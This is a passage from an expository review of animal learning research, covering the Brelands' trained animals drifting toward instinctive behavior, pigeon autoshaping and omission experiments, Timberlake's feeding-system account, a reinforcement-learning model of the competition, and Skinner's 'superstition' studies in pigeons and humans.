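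He called their interpretation of the pigs and the capsule chickens "plausible, however, and not disturbing," but objected that they had used only food as a reinforcer. Without a comparison, they could not be sure that the animals treated coins and capsules like food because food was the reward. A trainer could have rewarded some thirsty pigs with water and watched whether they rooted at the coins just as much. This is a fair criticism of their explanation, but it doesn't account for why the trained behavior broke down.

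Skinner also argued that learned behavior can intrude on inherited behavior. While he was training pigeons to guide missiles, one hungry bird worked on a schedule that produced very rapid pecking at a target. It then pecked at its grain too fast to take any into its mouth, and began to starve. This does not contradict the Brelands' principle, which is narrower than the claim that instinct always overrides learning. A single bird is enough to refute that broader claim, which the Brelands had invited readers to infer by writing of the "prepotency" of instinctive behavior. The example also makes learned and inherited behavior hard to separate, since pigeons eat by pecking.

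The same essay describes a demonstration closer to the Brelands' tasks, which Skinner used to explain gradual training. A rat pulled a chain to get a marble, carried the marble to a tube and dropped it in. The trainer had first rewarded the rat for any movement that rolled a marble over the edge of the floor, then gradually narrowed the edge and raised it into a tube. Skinner mentioned no drift, so carrying an object to a container for food need not go wrong in every species. But the Brelands' pigs usually took weeks or months to go wrong, and a demonstration may end long before that.

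Marian Breland, later Marian Breland Bailey, said in a 2001 interview published by CattleDog Publishing that biologists, anthropologists and psychologists interested in species differences had welcomed the paper. She recalled that many behavior analysts, the psychologists who worked in Skinner's tradition, thought the Brelands were abandoning operant conditioning, and that Skinner at first thought so too. She said the Brelands had not meant to abandon it and had wanted psychologists to look again at what other animals do.

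These are memories from forty years later, but the 1961 text partly supports her. It explicitly states that the Brelands did not mean to disparage conditioning techniques, but it also contains the phrase "a clear and utter failure of conditioning theory", so the critics had some reason to take offense. *Misbehavior* (Bailey and Bailey, 1993), a comment she wrote with her second husband, Robert Bailey, still faulted many behavior analysts for failing to recognize how much species differences mattered.

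### How trainers worked around drift

The Brelands' company stayed in business despite drift. According to CattleDog Publishing, it trained more than 15,000 animals of 140 species over 47 years. The Brelands' 1961 paper offers no general remedy, but it describes two practical solutions, neither of which involved changing the reward. They changed the act they wanted from the scratching chickens, turning them into dancers, and they put the cage back around the baseball chickens to keep them away from the ball.

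Their other acts often made similar use of natural behavior. The University of Central Arkansas' *Evolutionary Influences*, a web page about the company and its IQ Zoo, describes a duck that seemed to play the guitar. It was dabbling its bill over the strings, the same movement ducks use to find food. The animals at the IQ Zoo seldom had to learn wholly new movements, and the trainers relied on carefully observing animals in their natural habitats. By 1961 the Brelands found the work of ethologists, biologists who study instinctive behavior, more useful for practical control than recent reports from American learning laboratories.

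Raccoons at the Brelands' company played basketball, as photographs in the University of Central Arkansas' *raccoon reinforcement* show. According to a popular story, the Brelands solved the raccoon's problem with coins by replacing them with a basketball, which was too large to rub or dip in the same way, but neither the photographs' captions nor the 1961 paper presents the game as a cure. The explanation is reasonable, since a different object might not set off the same handling. To test it, a trainer would have to give the ball to a raccoon that had already failed with coins and keep it performing long enough to see whether the rubbing returned.

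The Brelands reported no remedy for the pigs' behavior. Making the pigs hungrier should have made food a stronger reinforcer, but they kept rooting at the coins.

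## Laboratory experiments on why animals misbehave

The Brelands' pigs may have rooted at coins because food eventually followed the rooting, or because the coins had come to signal food and rooting was a Pavlovian response to that signal. The trainers could not tell these causes apart, but experimenters could by controlling exactly which acts were followed by food.

### Pecking at a light that predicts food

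In the 1960s, experimenters who wanted a pigeon to peck a lighted key usually began by shaping it. Brown and Jenkins (1968), in *Auto-shaping of the pigeon's key-peck*, skipped the shaping and instead lit the key briefly and then presented grain, regardless of what the bird had done. Psychologists call this procedure autoshaping. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, report that 68 of Brown and Jenkins's 70 pigeons pecked the key at some point during 160 trials, and that most of them made their first peck between trials 20 and 40.

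Once a bird has pecked, the grain that follows may strengthen pecking by accident. This can't explain the first peck, however, because there was no earlier peck for food to strengthen. Brown and Jenkins therefore measured when the first peck came. They also ran comparison groups in which the food came before the light or the two were unrelated, and these birds did not reliably start pecking.

This does not quite rule out accidental reinforcement. Skinner's group taught a pigeon to bowl by first feeding it for merely looking at the ball. In autoshaping, the food may often arrive while the bird is looking at the lit key, and later while it is standing nearby, and a series of these accidental rewards could shape the first peck. A stronger test must ensure that food never follows a peck.

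### When pecking cancels the food

An omission schedule cancels the reward whenever the animal makes the response. Fred Sheffield first used it to study salivation in dogs, and one dog, Vicki, kept salivating through 800 trials even though salivating lost her the food. Williams and Williams applied the method to pigeons in 1969. They lit a key for six seconds, then gave the bird grain if it had not pecked the key. A peck turned off the light and canceled the grain for that trial.

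Ten birds trained under this omission schedule from the beginning. All ten started to peck, and nine kept pecking. Other birds had received food after pecking in earlier training. They pecked slightly less after the switch to the omission schedule but continued for more than 1,000 trials. This is misbehavior in the strict sense, since each peck prevented the bird from getting food. Food could still accidentally reward a bird for standing near the key, which would bring its beak within range. But food never followed a peck, so it could not have reinforced the peck itself.

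The birds kept pecking even though they had probably learned that pecking the original key lost them food. The evidence comes from later experiments in the series, which *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) describes in detail. Williams and Williams added a second key that lit up and went dark together with the original, but pecks at it had no effect. The birds mostly pecked the second key. When the experimenters swapped the roles of the two keys without warning, the birds soon switched to the key that was now harmless.

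Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, tested the same point within individual birds. On some trials the key was red and a peck canceled the food. On others the key was white and food came regardless of pecking, but only about as often as the bird got it on red trials. Without this matching, a bird might have pecked the red key less only because its pecking had made red a poorer signal of food. Even with the matching, the birds were sensitive to the cancellation, but it did not eliminate their pecking.

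Pigeons may make more than one kind of key peck. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, measured how long each peck lasted. A bird's initial pecks were short under every procedure. Rewarding particular pecks changed the number of long pecks but not short ones. They proposed that short pecks come from the pigeon's normal feeding and that food increases them directly, whereas long pecks depend on their consequences. An experimenter who counts every switch closure as the same response would miss this difference.

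### How the reward shapes the response

Skinner had objected that the Brelands never compared food with another reward. Jenkins and Bruce Moore made that comparison in 1973 with pigeons that were both hungry and thirsty. One signal came before food and another before water, in random order. Most birds responded to the food signal much as they eat and to the water signal much as they drink. The same bird did both within a session, so what each signal predicted can explain the difference, but the bird's hunger or thirst can't.

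Rats behave similarly toward levers. In an experiment by Peterson and colleagues that Lewon and Domjan review, a lit lever slid into the chamber for 15 seconds and food followed. A lever on the opposite wall was not followed by food. The rats came to touch the food lever more, mostly by licking and gnawing it. Rats rewarded with electrical brain stimulation instead of food mostly sniffed and pawed at the lever.

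The animal's response also depends on the kind of signal. Rats approached a light that Cleland and Davey had paired with food, but when the signal was a clicking sound, they went to the food cup and explored it. A rat cannot gnaw a sound, so its response can interfere little with a task that requires it to collect food from a cup. A coin is a much worse signal because the animal has to pick it up and carry it, and so is already holding it in its mouth or paws when it should let go.

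### Rats with tokens

*A study of misbehavior* (Boakes, Poli and colleagues, 1978) describes a laboratory version of the Brelands' coin task. The researchers trained rats to obtain ball bearings and drop them into a hole for food or water. Many rats were slow to deliver the balls and often tried to chew them first.

The rats delivered the balls more slowly for food than for water. If they had merely found the balls awkward or interesting, the type of reward should have made no difference. Water may have been the more effective reward, which would explain the faster deliveries but not why the rats chewed the balls. Boakes and colleagues concluded that two tendencies were competing. A ball that leads to food elicits feeding responses such as chewing, but the rat has to let go of the ball to earn the food.

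Hunger did not change how long the rats took, although the Brelands had thought that it strengthened their pigs' rooting. This result suggests that the pigs might have got worse at the same rate without the extra hunger, but it does not settle the matter, because pigs are a different species and the Brelands' pigs worked for their entire daily food. All four experiments used the same group of rats, so habits from an earlier experiment could have carried over into a later one.

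### Ball bearings, crickets and the feeding system

William Timberlake, a psychologist at Indiana University, thought that competition was only part of the explanation. In 1982, he, Wahl and King reported on rats that met a ball bearing rolling through their chamber shortly before food arrived. Timberlake and Washburne (1989), in *Feeding ecology and laboratory predatory behavior toward live and artificial moving prey*, write that rats in this situation dig at the bearing, chase it, seize it, carry it off, bite it and turn it in their forepaws. Rats also do these things when catching insects, but these laboratory rats had never met live prey.

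In Timberlake's view, an animal comes to an experiment with an organized feeding system. The system includes sensitivity to certain features of objects, such as movement and size, and ready-made behaviors such as pouncing or gnawing. It also includes motives, and limits on how experience can change each part. Food in the experiment engages the system, and a token that signals food then elicits whichever part it fits. A small object that rolls past just before a meal fits the part a rat uses for hunting. A result from Timberlake and Melcer also supports this reading, since poisoning rats prevented eating but not predatory responses to the bearing. The rats had apparently been treating the bearing as prey to catch rather than as food to eat.

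If this is right, species that hunt more in the wild should react more strongly to a rolling bearing. Timberlake and Washburne tested seven laboratory-bred rodent species, which they ranked by how much fast-moving prey field studies had reported them eating. They then dropped a live cricket into the home cage of each of six animals per species and timed how long each animal took to start eating it, up to ten minutes.

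| Species, from most to least carnivorous | Average time to start eating | Animals that killed the cricket |
|---|---|---|
| Grasshopper mouse | 9 seconds | 100% |
| California mouse | 24 seconds | 100% |
| Deer mouse | 129 seconds | 83% |
| White-footed mouse | 140 seconds | 83% |
| Mongolian gerbil | 403 seconds | 33% |
| Egyptian spiny mouse | 408 seconds | 33% |
| Cotton rat | Did not eat it | 0% |

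Next, four new animals of each species encountered ten ball bearings a day. In some sessions the bearing rolled through alone, in others a food pellet followed it, and in others the animal had to touch the bearing to get the pellet. When they had to touch the bearing, the more carnivorous species approached it more often (a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match) and touched it more often (0.75). Species also tended to handle the bearing the way they handled crickets.

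The more carnivorous species tended to approach and touch the bearing more even in the baseline sessions, which involved no food. The correlations with carnivory were 0.88 for approaching and 0.86 for touching. Pavlovian conditioning cannot have produced this difference between species, since the bearing did not yet signal food. However, the sample included only seven species, and their ranking by carnivory was partly a matter of judgment. When Timberlake and Washburne ranked the California mouse fourth instead of second, the baseline correlations fell to about 0.7 and were no longer statistically reliable.

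These results also make it more likely that movement was what set the Brelands' vending-machine chickens grabbing at capsules.

### Hamsters that would not wash for food

Sara Shettleworth asked which acts food can strengthen, rather than which acts intrude when food is the reward. In experiments she published in 1973 and 1975, she gave hungry golden hamsters food for performing one of several natural actions in an unfamiliar open area. Digging, rearing up on the hind legs, scrabbling at a wall and pressing a bar all increased. Washing the face, scratching with a hind leg and scent marking hardly changed, and individual bouts became shorter over the sessions.

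A low starting rate does not explain why face washing in hamsters responds poorly to reward. Under the update rule for a simple artificial learner, reward acts slowly on whatever the learner seldom does. Hunger and unfamiliar surroundings both reduce grooming in hamsters, so perhaps there was too little face washing to reward. Shettleworth (1978), in *Reinforcement and the organization of behavior in golden hamsters*, removed both obstacles by using well-fed hamsters in their home cages and rewarding them with sunflower seeds or strips of nest paper. Rearing and scrabbling again increased quickly, and face washing increased little or not at all. Spraying the animals with water made them wash more to begin with, but it did not improve their performance for reward.

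The hamsters were aware that face washing brought a reward. They learned to interrupt their washing to collect a seed or a strip of paper, but they did not go on to wash at a high rate. Shettleworth considered calling face washing involuntary, meaning that it does not respond to its consequences. This doesn't fit well either, because punishment affected face washing more than it affected rearing.

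The early results fit Timberlake's account. The actions that food strengthened were the ones that hunger also increases, and they may well be how hamsters look for food. The 1978 results are harder to fit, because the same actions increased when the hamsters were not hungry and the reward was nest paper. If a feeding system alone determined which actions reward can strengthen, one would expect nest paper to favor a different set. Perhaps rearing and scrabbling help a hamster get many things it wants, or perhaps grooming is unusual.

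### Competition or a feeding system

According to the competition account, a signal of reward elicits a built-in response, the schedule requires a different one, and behavior depends on which is stronger. The omission experiments are its best evidence. The birds kept pecking even though pecking was never rewarded, which can't be explained if all behavior follows from its consequences. But consequences weren't irrelevant, because the birds moved their pecks to a harmless key when they could. The rats' slower deliveries for food than for water also fit the account, provided that food elicits more handling of the ball.

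The competition account does not by itself predict what the built-in response will be. In its simplest version, the animal treats the signal as a substitute for the reward. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, compared the Brelands' cases with autoshaping and found this description better than an explanation by reward, though "still not completely satisfactory." It does not fully explain why rats gnaw a lever, chase a ball bearing and go to the food cup when they hear a clicker, although all three signal food. Timberlake's account explains these differences better, because it ties the response to how the signal fits the animal's ways of finding food. It also explains why hunting species took more interest in the bearing before it had signaled anything.

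But the feeding-system account does little to predict how strong the intruding act will be. If hunger energizes the whole system, one might expect hungrier rats to chew more and deliver their tokens more slowly, and they did not. The competition account can explain this result more easily, since hunger could strengthen both the urge to chew the ball and the motive to exchange it for food, with no net effect. Its weakness is that it could also have explained the opposite result.

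The accounts mostly answer different questions and can both be true, but they differ on whether the token's physical properties matter beyond what it predicts. An experimenter could test this by giving rats the same food, after the same delay, for delivering either a token that rolls or one that stays put. If only prediction matters, the rats should misbehave equally with both. Timberlake's account predicts more misbehavior with the rolling token.

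### A model of the competition

An ordinary reinforcement-learning program solves the omission schedule easily. Only one action earns food, so the program learns to take it. In *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) added a built-in push toward pecking to make such a program behave like the pigeons. The push grows with the amount of food the bird expects.

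On each trial the simulated bird either pecks or withholds its peck. Withholding earns a reward of 1 and pecking earns 0. The model keeps three running averages:

- v, the average reward per trial, which is how much food the light predicts.
- q(withhold), the average reward on trials when the bird withheld.
- q(peck), the average reward on trials when it pecked.

After each trial, the model moves the relevant averages a small fraction of the way toward the reward the bird just received. For example, if v is 0.5 and the fraction is one tenth, a trial that ends with food raises v to 0.55.

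The learned worth of an action is how much better than average it pays, so it is q(withhold) − v for withholding and q(peck) − v for pecking. If that were all, the bird would soon withhold nearly every time. The model then adds the built-in push, which is equal to v and applies only to pecking. A weight ω (omega), between 0 and 1, sets how much the push counts compared with what the bird has learned:

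strength of withholding = (1 − ω) × (q(withhold) − v)

strength of pecking = (1 − ω) × (q(peck) − v) + ω × v

Finally, the model turns the two strengths into a probability. The stronger action is more likely, and a number μ (mu) determines how decisively it wins:

p(withhold) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ × (strength of withholding − strength of pecking)))

With enough training, q(withhold) approaches 1 and q(peck) approaches 0. Since the bird eats only when it withholds, v settles at p, the share of trials on which it withholds. The difference between the two strengths is then (1 − ω) − ωp. At ω = 2/3 and p = 1/2, this is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so the bird pecks on exactly half the trials, whatever the value of μ. When ω is above 2/3, the built-in push is stronger and the bird pecks on more than half the trials.

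Dayan and colleagues set ω to 0.8 and μ to 5 in one of their simulations. With these values, the bird settles into withholding on about 38% of trials, so v is 0.38. The strength of withholding is 0.2 × (1 − 0.38), or about 0.12. The strength of pecking is 0.2 × (0 − 0.38) + 0.8 × 0.38, or about 0.23. Pecking is stronger by roughly 0.1, and with this difference the last formula again gives a probability of about 38% for withholding. The bird has correctly learned that withholding earns food and pecking does not, but it still loses its food on about six trials in ten.

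The same calculation for other weights, again with μ = 5, gives the following shares:

| Weight of the built-in push (ω) | Trials on which the bird withholds and eats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 95% |
| 2/3 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% |
| 1 | 24% |

Even when the built-in push to peck has all the weight, the simulated bird doesn't peck on every trial. Each peck cancels a feeding, so frequent pecking makes the light a poor signal of food, which weakens the push. When the bird holds back, it gets fed more often, and the push grows stronger again.

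The model also explains why the same push usually helps. If the schedule rewards pecking, the built-in response and the learned one agree, and the bird learns faster. Dayan and colleagues note that autoshaping produces reliable pecking sooner than a schedule that feeds the bird only when it pecks. In *Values and actions in aversion*, Dayan and Seymour (2009) argue more generally that learning arbitrary actions is powerful but demanding, and that evolution has therefore given animals ready-made but inflexible alternatives. An animal that approaches signals of food will usually be fed sooner, but not under the omission schedule.

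Dayan and colleagues also simulated an animal in a maze of 8 by 12 squares to show that the problem is not limited to pecking. Food lay just inside a fence shaped like the letter n, and the animal already had a nearly optimal policy for reaching it from every square. They then turned on a light elsewhere in the maze. The light attracted the animal because it had come before food in the past, and ω again set the strength of the attraction. At low weights, the animal still went to the food. At intermediate weights, it was likely to visit the light first if it started within an area around the light. At high weights, the light drew it in from almost anywhere in the maze. One would expect the animal to go on to the food afterward, so the light would delay the meal rather than prevent it.

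Real animals have made worse mistakes of this kind. Wolfgang Köhler put food on the far side of a boomerang-shaped fence. Dogs released at a distance ran around the fence, but those released close to the food ran straight at it and got stuck. Wayne Hershberger put chicks in an apparatus where they had to run away from food to reach it, and they could not learn to do so. In both experiments, running straight at the food failed, and the animals could see the food, which presumably made the attraction strong.

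The model shows that a competition of this kind can produce the pigeons' behavior, but it is a weak test of whether it does. Dayan and colleagues chose the values of ω themselves, and by changing ω alone they could produce anything from almost no pecking to a great deal. They also assumed that pecking is the built-in response. To model a pig with a coin, a researcher would have to specify rooting as the built-in response, and Timberlake's account is one way to work out which response to specify. The maze simulation involved no learning.

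It also doesn't directly explain why the Brelands' animals got worse over weeks. Dayan and colleagues suggest that practice changes how an animal controls a trained act. Early on, the animal anticipates the results of its actions, including that handling the coin will delay its food. With practice the act becomes a habit, which runs on stored values without looking ahead, and the built-in response can override it more easily. Experimenters could test this by damaging the brain areas that support one kind of control or the other and observing whether misbehavior changes. The idea is plausible, but the pigeons are weak evidence for it, since ten of them faced the omission rule from the start and so had no well-practiced habit of withholding that they could lose.

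### Controlled experiments and individual differences

The trainers had watched their animals for longer than most experiments last, but they could not rule out accidental reward. The omission schedule rules it out for the peck itself. The experiments also provide a failure rate, which the Brelands' reports lacked. Nine of the ten pigeons that began on omission kept pecking, though Williams and Williams had designed the task to produce failure.

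The tenth bird, P19, collected more than 90% of the food available to it. Sanabria and colleagues later ran a similar experiment in which most of the pigeons behaved more like P19. Their birds' pecking dropped to about the level seen after food has stopped altogether. The one difference in procedure was that the light stayed on for a fixed time even if the bird pecked, whereas a peck in the original experiment turned it off.

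Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the birds themselves may have differed. When a lever signals food in autoshaping experiments, some rats, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and gnaw it, while others, called goal-trackers, go straight to where the food will appear. Lesaint and colleagues built a model with two learning systems, one that plans ahead and one that attaches value to objects such as the key. When the second system had a weight of 0.9, the simulated pigeons kept pecking and lost almost half of their food. At a weight of 0.2, they soon stopped pecking. The model could reproduce both sets of results with almost nothing changed except this weight.

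This explanation is right only if the two laboratories used mostly different kinds of pigeon, because the simulation gives both groups the same task. Lesaint and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in procedure may also have contributed. They set the weights by hand to match the published results, so the match is not independent evidence. A more convincing test would be to sort pigeons by their behavior in ordinary autoshaping and then predict which ones would keep pecking under omission.

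Experimenters already sort rats this way. *Dissociable dopaminergic and pavlovian influences in goal-trackers and sign-trackers* used the ratio of lever presses to food magazine visits over the last two days of autoshaping. The sign-trackers approached and pressed the lever more, as expected, but the two groups did not reliably differ in how often they visited the magazine. All of these rats had already learned to work for food, which probably taught them to check the magazine whatever their natural inclination. An animal's attraction to signals therefore depends partly on what it has learned. The task may matter too. The Brelands reported that one pig after another failed with the coins, which would be surprising if only some pigs were susceptible.

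## Experiments on superstition and accidental reward

Two decades before the omission experiments with pigeons, Skinner gave pigeons food on a timer, regardless of what they did. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), he kept the birds at 75% of their well-fed weight and put them in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper within reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically 15 seconds apart, so the food followed whatever the bird happened to be doing.

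Six of the eight birds developed responses so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counterclockwise two or three times between feedings. Another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two birds swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements toward the floor without touching it. Skinner had not seen any of these responses in noticeable strength before the feedings began.

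Skinner explained the rituals by chance and feedback. If the hopper appears while the bird happens to be turning, the food makes turning more likely. The bird is then more likely to be turning when the hopper next appears, which strengthens the habit further. The interval between feedings has to be short, because a long one gives the bird time to do many other things and the new habit time to weaken. Fifteen seconds worked very well and a minute much less so, although one established response stayed strong when he stretched the interval to two minutes.

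Skinner recorded only one ritual mechanically. It began as a sharp movement of the head to the left and changed over many hours into a hop from the right foot to the left. When food came once a minute, the bird waited 10 to 20 seconds after eating and then hopped rapidly until the next feeding. After Skinner stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped hopping. The hop returned when he gave free food again. He extinguished it a second time, and when free food resumed, the bird walked about the cage instead and never hopped again.

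If free food simply called up a fixed pattern of behavior, one would not expect a bird to hop one month and walk the next. Skinner also relied on the variety of the rituals. He compared the pigeons to a bowler who twists his arm after releasing the ball, but he thought the bowler's movement carried over from cases where pushing a thing really does move it. He saw no such carryover in the pigeons because their movements differed so much from bird to bird.

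Skinner's report is only a few pages long, and Steele (2019) lists the details it omits, including the number of sessions and how soon food followed each response. The timing is the most serious omission because Skinner's explanation depends on it.

### What the birds did, second by second

Staddon and Simmelhag filled that gap in 1971. They gave four pigeons two seconds of free grain, every 12 seconds in some sessions and at irregular intervals averaging about 8 seconds in others. An observer pressed buttons to record when each of 16 kinds of behavior occurred. Each bird had between 72 and 137 daily sessions, with 64 feedings per session.

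The birds' behavior settled into two parts. Soon after eating, they circled, flapped their wings, pecked the floor or sidestepped along the feeder wall. Staddon and Simmelhag called these acts interim activities, and they varied from bird to bird. Later in the interval each bird switched to a terminal response, which usually lasted until the food came. In the end all four birds had the same terminal response, pecking at the wall around the feeder.

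Food rarely arrived during an interim activity, so accidental reinforcement explains these activities poorly. Staddon and Simmelhag suspected that Skinner had sometimes been watching interim activities, which early in training can be more striking than the terminal response. His turning bird may be an example, but his hopping bird is not, because it hopped right up to the moment of feeding.

Chance pairing is an even weaker explanation for how pecking appeared. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening, so food most often arrived while they were doing that. By Skinner's reasoning, this should have become their ritual, but it stopped abruptly. Bird 49 did almost nothing else for seven sessions, then in the eighth began pecking the wall, which it had not done in any earlier session. The change looks more like autoshaping,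 with the time since the last meal taking the place of the lighted key.

The pecking also varied with the chance of food. On the irregular schedule, food never came between 13 and 21 seconds after the previous delivery, and two of the birds pecked a little less in the middle of that stretch. When Staddon and Simmelhag made food depend on pecking a key, the overall pattern hardly changed. They suggested that in experiments of this kind the contingency may mostly determine where a pigeon pecks, rather than how or how often.

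Not every bird fits the pattern. One pigeon's terminal response was to keep its head in the feeder through a whole series of sessions, and it switched to pecking only after the schedule changed. Staddon and Simmelhag did not think the idea that pecking substitutes for eating could explain every ritual.

### Tests of chance pairing

Timberlake and Lucas, in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), ran nine experiments to choose among three explanations: chance pairing of behavior with food, pecking as a substitute for eating, and a wider set of food-seeking behaviors that regular feeding triggers. In most of them, four pigeons received free food every 15 seconds, 40 times a day. The chamber was large, about 80 centimeters on a side, so that a bird could easily leave the feeder.

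In the first experiment, the birds often circled away after eating and then came back to the feeder wall. There they stepped from side to side, bumped the wall with their breasts, scratched at it, bobbed their heads and swung their necks, but none pecked it. This wall behavior appeared within the first two sessions and was much the same in all four birds, although one often stood still beside the feeder instead.

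Skinner had listed many of the same movements as separate rituals. Timberlake and Lucas also saw that some birds scratched more and others swung their necks more. An observer who noted only each bird's most conspicuous habit could have produced a list as varied as Skinner's.

They then changed the procedure in ways that should have mattered if chance pairing were responsible.

| Change to the procedure | What chance pairing would lead one to expect | What happened |
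|---|---|---|
| Shape two birds to peck the wall and two to turn, then make food free | The trained act persists, because food keeps following it | The trained act declined quickly in all four, and wall behavior replaced it |
| Stop the food for 12 sessions, then resume it | New rituals appear | The same wall behavior returned |
| Give food for staying near the feeder wall | Wall behavior increases | No consistent increase |
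| Cancel the food if the bird goes near the feeder wall | Wall behavior does not develop | All four birds developed it, and one kept it up |
| Move the feeder to the middle of the floor | Rituals vary as before | Two birds circled the middle with their heads down, as pigeons do when they forage on the ground; the other two mixed circling with bobbing at a wall |

The pretraining result is the most direct evidence against Skinner. Timberlake and Lucas had made one response very frequent in each bird, so food was more likely to follow it by chance, and the observer did not know which birds had learned to peck and which to turn. The training did have some lasting effect, since the birds that had learned to turn moved around more afterward.

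The second row is weaker than it looks because Timberlake and Lucas stopped the food only once. Skinner's bird also went back to hopping after its first extinction and changed to walking only after the second, so their experiment did not test the case he had reported.

In the omission experiment, a bird lost its next meal if it was close to the feeder wall after the first three seconds of the interval. All four birds still began to step, bump and bob along the wall, much as other pigeons had kept pecking a key that canceled their food. Losing meals did change their behavior. One bird soon stood still to the side instead, and two others gradually shifted to circling and bobbing toward the middle of the chamber. But birds given free food had already done all of these things, so the lost meals seem to have moved the pigeons from one existing behavior to another without producing a new one.

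Timberlake and Lucas also had trouble reproducing Staddon and Simmelhag's result, because their pigeons hardly pecked. When they ran four birds for 50 sessions, two eventually pecked in about a fifth of the observations. Breed and length of training both seemed to affect how much the birds pecked. If free food simply made birds act as though they were eating, pecking should have been common from early on.

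The food-seeking account fits circling, which is easy to recognize as a search for scattered seed, but it's hard to see how bumping a wall gets a pigeon fed. Timberlake and Lucas noticed that young pigeons step, bump and bob in a similar way when they beg their parents for food, but offered this only as a possible explanation.

Comparing species avoids part of the problem, because an observer can check whether behavior differs between species without knowing what the behavior is for. The critical review *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) describes such a comparison by Fernandez and Timberlake. When food arrived regardless of what the birds did, ring-necked doves behaved much like pigeons. Chickens mostly scratched, like the Brelands' dancing chickens, and also pecked at the floor.

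In an independent laboratory, Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988) used a computer instead of an observer to track the heads of three pigeons that received free food every 15 seconds (*Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*). All three developed behavior directed at the feeder wall, with an occasional loop away from it just after eating. The study was small, but it makes it unlikely that the similarity between birds came from how human observers classified what they saw.

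### Replies from defenders of accidental reinforcement

Skinner stood by his result in a later book, *Upon Further Reflection*. He wrote that he had repeated the experiment many times, often in front of a lecture audience, and that a hungry pigeon fed every 20 seconds soon showed a ritual of "unpredictable topography", or form. Lecture demonstrations are poor evidence of how varied the rituals are, because people count only the most noticeable act. But they do show the first minutes of training, which reports of the long experiments mostly did not describe in detail.

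Koichi Ono made this point more carefully in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans* (1990), arguing that the later pigeon experiments may not be true replications because they concentrated on behavior after it had become stable. Perhaps accidental reward shapes a bird's first habits, and the common pattern takes over later.

Timberlake and Lucas had considered a rival explanation, in which free food first triggers a common behavior and accidental reinforcement then maintains and modifies it. If so, the birds should behave alike at first and differ more over time. Timberlake and Lucas instead had the impression that behavior varied more at first and then settled into the common pattern, though they admitted that they had not measured this precisely. This impression counts against the idea that accidental reinforcement maintains the behavior, but it leaves open Ono's suggestion about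 the first few feedings.

The defenders also have experimental evidence. In *Superstitious key pecking after three peck-produced reinforcements*, Neuringer (1970) gave untrained pigeons grain for their first three pecks at a key, then gave them grain regardless of what they did. The birds were still pecking after about 50 sessions. If three earned rewards can create a habit that lasts that long, accidental ones might too.

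Ingvarsson and Fernandez doubt this reading. They note that Neuringer and others used lights that could have come to signal food, and a pigeon will peck at such a light even when pecking doesn't produce food. In many similar experiments, pecking fell when food no longer depended on it, often almost to nothing. One of these experiments matched the timing of food in the two conditions, at intervals from 5 to 240 seconds, so a change in how often food came can't explain the drop. Timberlake and Lucas suggested that pecking at a lit key persists because it closely resembles natural feeding, which would explain why their own birds stopped pecking a plain wall.

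The best evidence that accidental reinforcement exists may come from experiments on people. In *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, Catania and Cutts (1963) gave their subjects two buttons. Pressing one produced a reward about every 30 seconds on average, and pressing the other never did. Many people kept pressing the useless button, often just before a rewarded press on the working one. Catania and Cutts then required a delay between a press on the useless button and any reward, and people pressed that button less or stopped pressing it.

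They changed the timing directly, which the pigeon experiments seldom did. But the delay also meant that each press of the useless button put off the next reward. People may have stopped pressing it for that reason, even if their presses had never been rewarded by accident. A fairer test would separate the useless press from the reward without making anyone wait longer for it.

### Whether a pigeon can tell that it caused something

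Skinner wrote that his birds behaved "as if there were a causal relation" between their acts and the food. This could mean that pigeons can't tell free food from earned food. To test this, Peter Killeen had pigeons report whether they had turned off a light in a 1978 experiment. A key went dark either because the bird had pecked it or by itself. The bird then earned food by choosing one side key in the first case and the other in the second. The pigeons chose correctly on 80 to 90% of trials. They were more likely to report that they had turned off the light when it went out soon after a peck, or when that choice earned more food.

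Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (2023), repeated the test with six pigeons and three kinds of event. The birds were most accurate when a light went off, less accurate after a three-second blackout, and least accurate after food. Gomes-Ng and her colleagues concluded that superstition can come from a bias toward one answer as well as from failing to notice the contingency. Skinner's explanation could still hold, though, because his experiment used food, the event the birds judged least accurately. Eating for three seconds may make a bird forget what it was doing beforehand.

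### Students and preschoolers

In *Superstitious behavior in humans*, Ono (1987) seated 20 undergraduates in front of three levers and a counter. Points appeared on the counter every 30 or 60 seconds on average, at fixed or irregular intervals, along with a red lamp and a short buzz. Colored lights came on with no consistent relation to the points. Ono did not ask the students to do anything in particular, and nothing they did affected the points. Three of the 20 developed persistent superstitious behavior.

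In *Acquisition of Superstitious Behavior with Children*, Wagner and Morris (1980) used a mechanical clown that gave preschoolers marbles every 15 or 30 seconds. The children could trade the marbles for toys. Wagner and Morris scored videotapes for acts such as touching the clown or making faces. Between a third and a half of the 12 children seemed to acquire a superstition. Four others had favorite acts that the researchers hesitated to call superstitious, and three did very little. The length of the interval made no difference.

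Accidental reward therefore had no reliable effect on people in either experiment. The children's higher rate may reflect their age, but it may equally reflect the task or the scoring. Both experiments are also harder to interpret than those with pigeons because, as Ingvarsson and Fernandez point out, a person who can talk may form a theory after one coincidence and then act on it. Students already know that levers usually do something, and one who decides that the left lever gives points would keep pulling it even if the points did not directly strengthen the pulling.

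### A calculation for reward that ignores behavior

Skinner took differences between the birds' rituals as a sign that the rituals arose by accident, while Timberlake and Lucas took similarities as a sign of another cause. A simple mathematical model of an idealized learner shows why neither inference is safe, though no experiment described here tested the model directly.

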